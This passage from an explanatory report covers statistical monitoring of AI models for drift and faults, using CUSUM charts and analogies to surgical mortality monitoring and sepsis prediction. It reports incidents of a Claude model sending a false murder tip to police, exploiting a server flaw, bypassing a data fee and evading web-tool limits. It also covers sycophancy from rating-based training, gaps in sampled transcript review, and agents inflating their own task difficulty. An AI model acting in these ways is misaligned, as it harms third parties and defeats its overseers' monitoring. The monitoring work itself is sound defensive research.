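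One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial used the same kind of ratings as evidence of quality, so it was unlikely to reveal the fault. The side effect had no score, so better statistics would not have helped.

The table shows how long this fault and six faults in Anthropic's Claude models lasted. The dates for Claude come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

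| What changed | Start | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: retrained model | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray foreign characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: compiler bug in the choice of words | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
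| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In both years, users complained before Anthropic's own tests showed a decline, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The server fault shows why a small problem can be hard to detect in an overall rate. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load. Suppose 2% of normal answers were bad, and 6% of answers from the wrong servers were bad. The overall rate would have risen only to 2.03% at first, and a CUSUM with the threshold of 9.21 and exactly the right target would have needed about 3.5 million scored answers to detect the change. In the worst hour the rate would have been 2.64%, and about 9,700 answers would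 have been enough.

Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while most got none. A separate chart for short requests on each type of server would have shown the full rise to 6%, which takes about 344 answers to detect.

One of the 2026 faults resembles drift through context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation. After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, although its weights had not changed. The resemblance is only partial, because an agent in a feedback loop accumulates context instead of losing it.

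The longest delay concerned a single act. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and notified the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

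Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data, or used link shorteners to avoid its web tool's limits. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

A drift detector is poorly suited to catching an isolated act, which leaves no trend in a score. Catching one depends on how many transcripts someone checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing one transcript in 20 misses a single bad act 95% of the time, but if the act occurs in 59 transcripts,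 the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

None of these cases arose from feedback rounds. OpenAI had retrained its model, the faults in Claude came from infrastructure and product settings, and the false tip came from an automated test. The cases are evidence of how long a developer can take to notice a problem, but not of how often agents drift.

### A tracker that publishes its thresholds

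One commercial website, AI Stupid Level, does publish its detector. Its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes repeated tests of 25 models on fixed tasks in coding, reasoning and tool use. For each model and type of task, a Page-Hinkley test compares each day's median score with the running average, with a tolerance of 0.01. An alarm is raised when the test's cumulative sum exceeds 0.30 for coding or reasoning, or stays above 0.50 for three daily runs for tool use. The site publishes its measured false-alarm rates. On 8 November 2026, all 75 detectors were active and none had raised an alarm.

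The lack of alarms is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the running average falls along with the scores and hides part of any drop. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and one score drops permanently by 0.04 after ten days. The sum then rises to about 0.24 on average and declines again without reaching the alarm limit. If the same drop came after 100 stable days, it would cause an alarm in about 11 days.

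To detect sudden failures, the site runs two short tasks every hour and compares the results with the previous week's. In a replay of past data, this check caught all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, after a median of four hours, though falls that large are easy to detect. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper, criticises research on detectors for focusing on artificial changes and overlooking the false alarms that build up under continuous monitoring.

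Because the tasks are fixed, the site can show that a provider has changed a model without notice, but not that an agent has learned harmful behavior from its own feedback.

### One patient on a surgeon's chart

A surgeon who operates on sicker patients will have more deaths, and on an ordinary CUSUM chart those deaths would look like poor surgery. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) therefore weights each outcome by the patient's risk before the operation. The data came from 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998, and 6.6% of the patients died within 30 days of surgery.

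They estimated the risk of death $p$ from the Parsonnet score $X$, which combines factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.68 + 0.077\,X.$$

The published formula has 0.77 in place of 0.077, but only the smaller number gives the risks that Steiner and colleagues report. The chart tests for a doubling of the odds of death, $p/(1-p)$. Each death adds $\log\frac{2}{1+p}$ to the sum, and each survival subtracts $\log(1+p)$.

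For a patient with a score of 50, the formula gives a 54% risk of death, and doubling the odds raises it to 70%. If the patient dies, the sum goes up by $\log(0.703/0.542) = 0.26$. If the patient survives, it goes down by 0.43, because survival would have been much less likely with a poor surgeon. For a patient with a score of 0, whose risk is 2.5%, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts only 0.024.

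The chart raises an alarm when it reaches 4.5. That would take seven deaths in a row among the lowest-risk patients, or 18 among patients with a score of 50. Steiner and colleagues put the average run length (ARL) at about 9,600 patients, or roughly nine years of work at this centre. They ran a second chart to detect a halving of the odds of death. An alarm on the second chart means that the risk model has become too pessimistic and that the first chart will be slow to detect a later decline in performance.

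The adjustment also prevents undeserved praise. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, so on an unadjusted chart the trainees seemed much better than their colleagues. But they had simpler cases, and when an operation went badly wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. Agents that pass difficult tasks to one another could seem better than they are for the same reason, so an operator should record both which agent started a task and which finished it.

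*Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* cites an analysis in which a CUSUM chart would have given earlier warning of excess deaths in a series of heart operations on newborns. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner warn that adding up results over a period before assessing them can delay detection. In their simulations, the risk-adjusted CUSUM did much better than another widely used chart that is also updated after every patient.

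### Easy and difficult topics

Risk adjustment applies directly to agents. Suppose that three quarters of the posting agent's posts are about gardening, of which 1% are harmful at round zero, and a quarter are about politics, of which 5% are harmful, so the overall rate is 2%. If the agent writes only about politics during an election, the rate rises to 5% although the agent has not changed. The CUSUM built for a rise from 2% to 6% would raise a false alarm after about 30 rounds.

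With the weights Steiner and colleagues used, a harmful post about politics adds 0.64 to the sum and a harmless one subtracts 0.049. If 5% of political posts are harmful, the sum tends downward. An operator can measure the normal rate for each topic by restarting the agent from round zero. A hospital monitoring a surgeon cannot do this, so it has to rely on data from past patients.

Franck and colleagues generalise the chart so that it can detect other errors in a predicted risk $x$. They describe the true risk as

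$$g(x) = \frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma} + (1-x)^{\gamma}}.$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the odds double. Changing $\gamma$ alters how strongly the true risk depends on the predicted risk, so an operator could look for an agent that gets worse mainly on topics that were already risky. The chart uses only predictions and outcomes, so it suits models whose inner workings the operator cannot inspect.

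An agent must not rate the difficulty of its own tasks. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how hard the coronary arteries are to operate on, because a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. An agent that learned to label its tasks as sensitive would gain the same advantage.

### After the alarm

False alarms can be frequent across a whole profession even when the average run length (ARL) is long. If 1,000 surgeons each operated on 200 patients a year and the ARL were 9,600 patients, about 20 surgeons would face a false alarm every year. Limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) would reduce the share of alarms that are false but would not show which ones they are.

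The case of Harold Shipman, a British general practitioner convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, led researchers to consider monitoring death rates among general practitioners' patients in the same way. A high death rate can have an innocent explanation, such as a large number of patients in nursing homes. A flag on such a chart is therefore a reason to look at a doctor's records but is not enough to justify an accusation.

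Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the deaths that triggered an alarm. The assessor may find a risk factor that the model lacks, or poor care by someone else on the team. If a new risk factor explains the deaths consistently, it should be added to the model.

For agents, an operator can investigate in similar stages, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Restarts on the current tasks show whether the topic or the classifier caused the increase. If neither did, a reviewer can read the posts that raised the sum. The operator needs to search the agent's memory for the cause only after that. If the possible harm is serious, it makes sense to pause the agent first, which is usually easier than suspending a doctor.

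The reviewer's independence matters here too. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some automated flags on its training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have as a result. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers may come to expect innocent explanations because they are common.

### Predictions that change the outcome

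Some medical algorithms change the outcomes they predict. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, discuss a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its warnings make doctors more likely to give antibiotics, which prevent some of the predicted emergencies. If the operator only compares predictions with outcomes, a warning that prevented an emergency looks like a false alarm.

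Monitoring only untreated patients avoids that error but creates another. Suppose 800 patients have a 5% risk of serious illness and 200 have a 40% risk. Without treatment, 12% of all 1,000 would fall seriously ill. If doctors treat 180 of the high-risk patients, the rate among the untreated drops to 5.9%, although the patients' underlying risk has not changed.

The solution that Feng and colleagues propose is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a prediction of 40%, the share who fall ill should stay at 40%, however many others receive treatment. They prove that this comparison is valid under either of two conditions. One is that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction, or on other recorded factors that the comparison also takes into account. The other allows doctors to use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias

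$$h(q) = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid q] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid q, \text{untreated}]$$

stays the same over time. Here $q$ is the predicted risk, $Y$ is the observed outcome and $Y(0)$ is the outcome that a patient would have without treatment. A constant bias cancels out when the monitor compares later patients with earlier ones.

The number of untreated patients at each risk level can still change as doctors come to trust the algorithm more or less. Feng and colleagues therefore use a CUSUM whose limits adapt to the incoming patients, and applied it to a risk model whose predictions became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the example above, only 20 high-risk patients remain untreated, so evidence about that group accumulates ten times more slowly.

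A similar problem arises when reviewers hold back an agent's risky posts and the operator measures harm by complaints about the published ones. Comparing posts with the same risk score would help as long as the reviewers' standards stay constant. But reviewers may become stricter when they notice more abuse. The published posts at each score would then draw fewer complaints even as the agent got worse, which violates both conditions.

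The method also assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't affect the next patient's, whereas an agent may learn from every post that reviewers reject. However, people can label a random sample of the rejected posts, while nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. These labels describe a post's content but not the replies it would have provoked.
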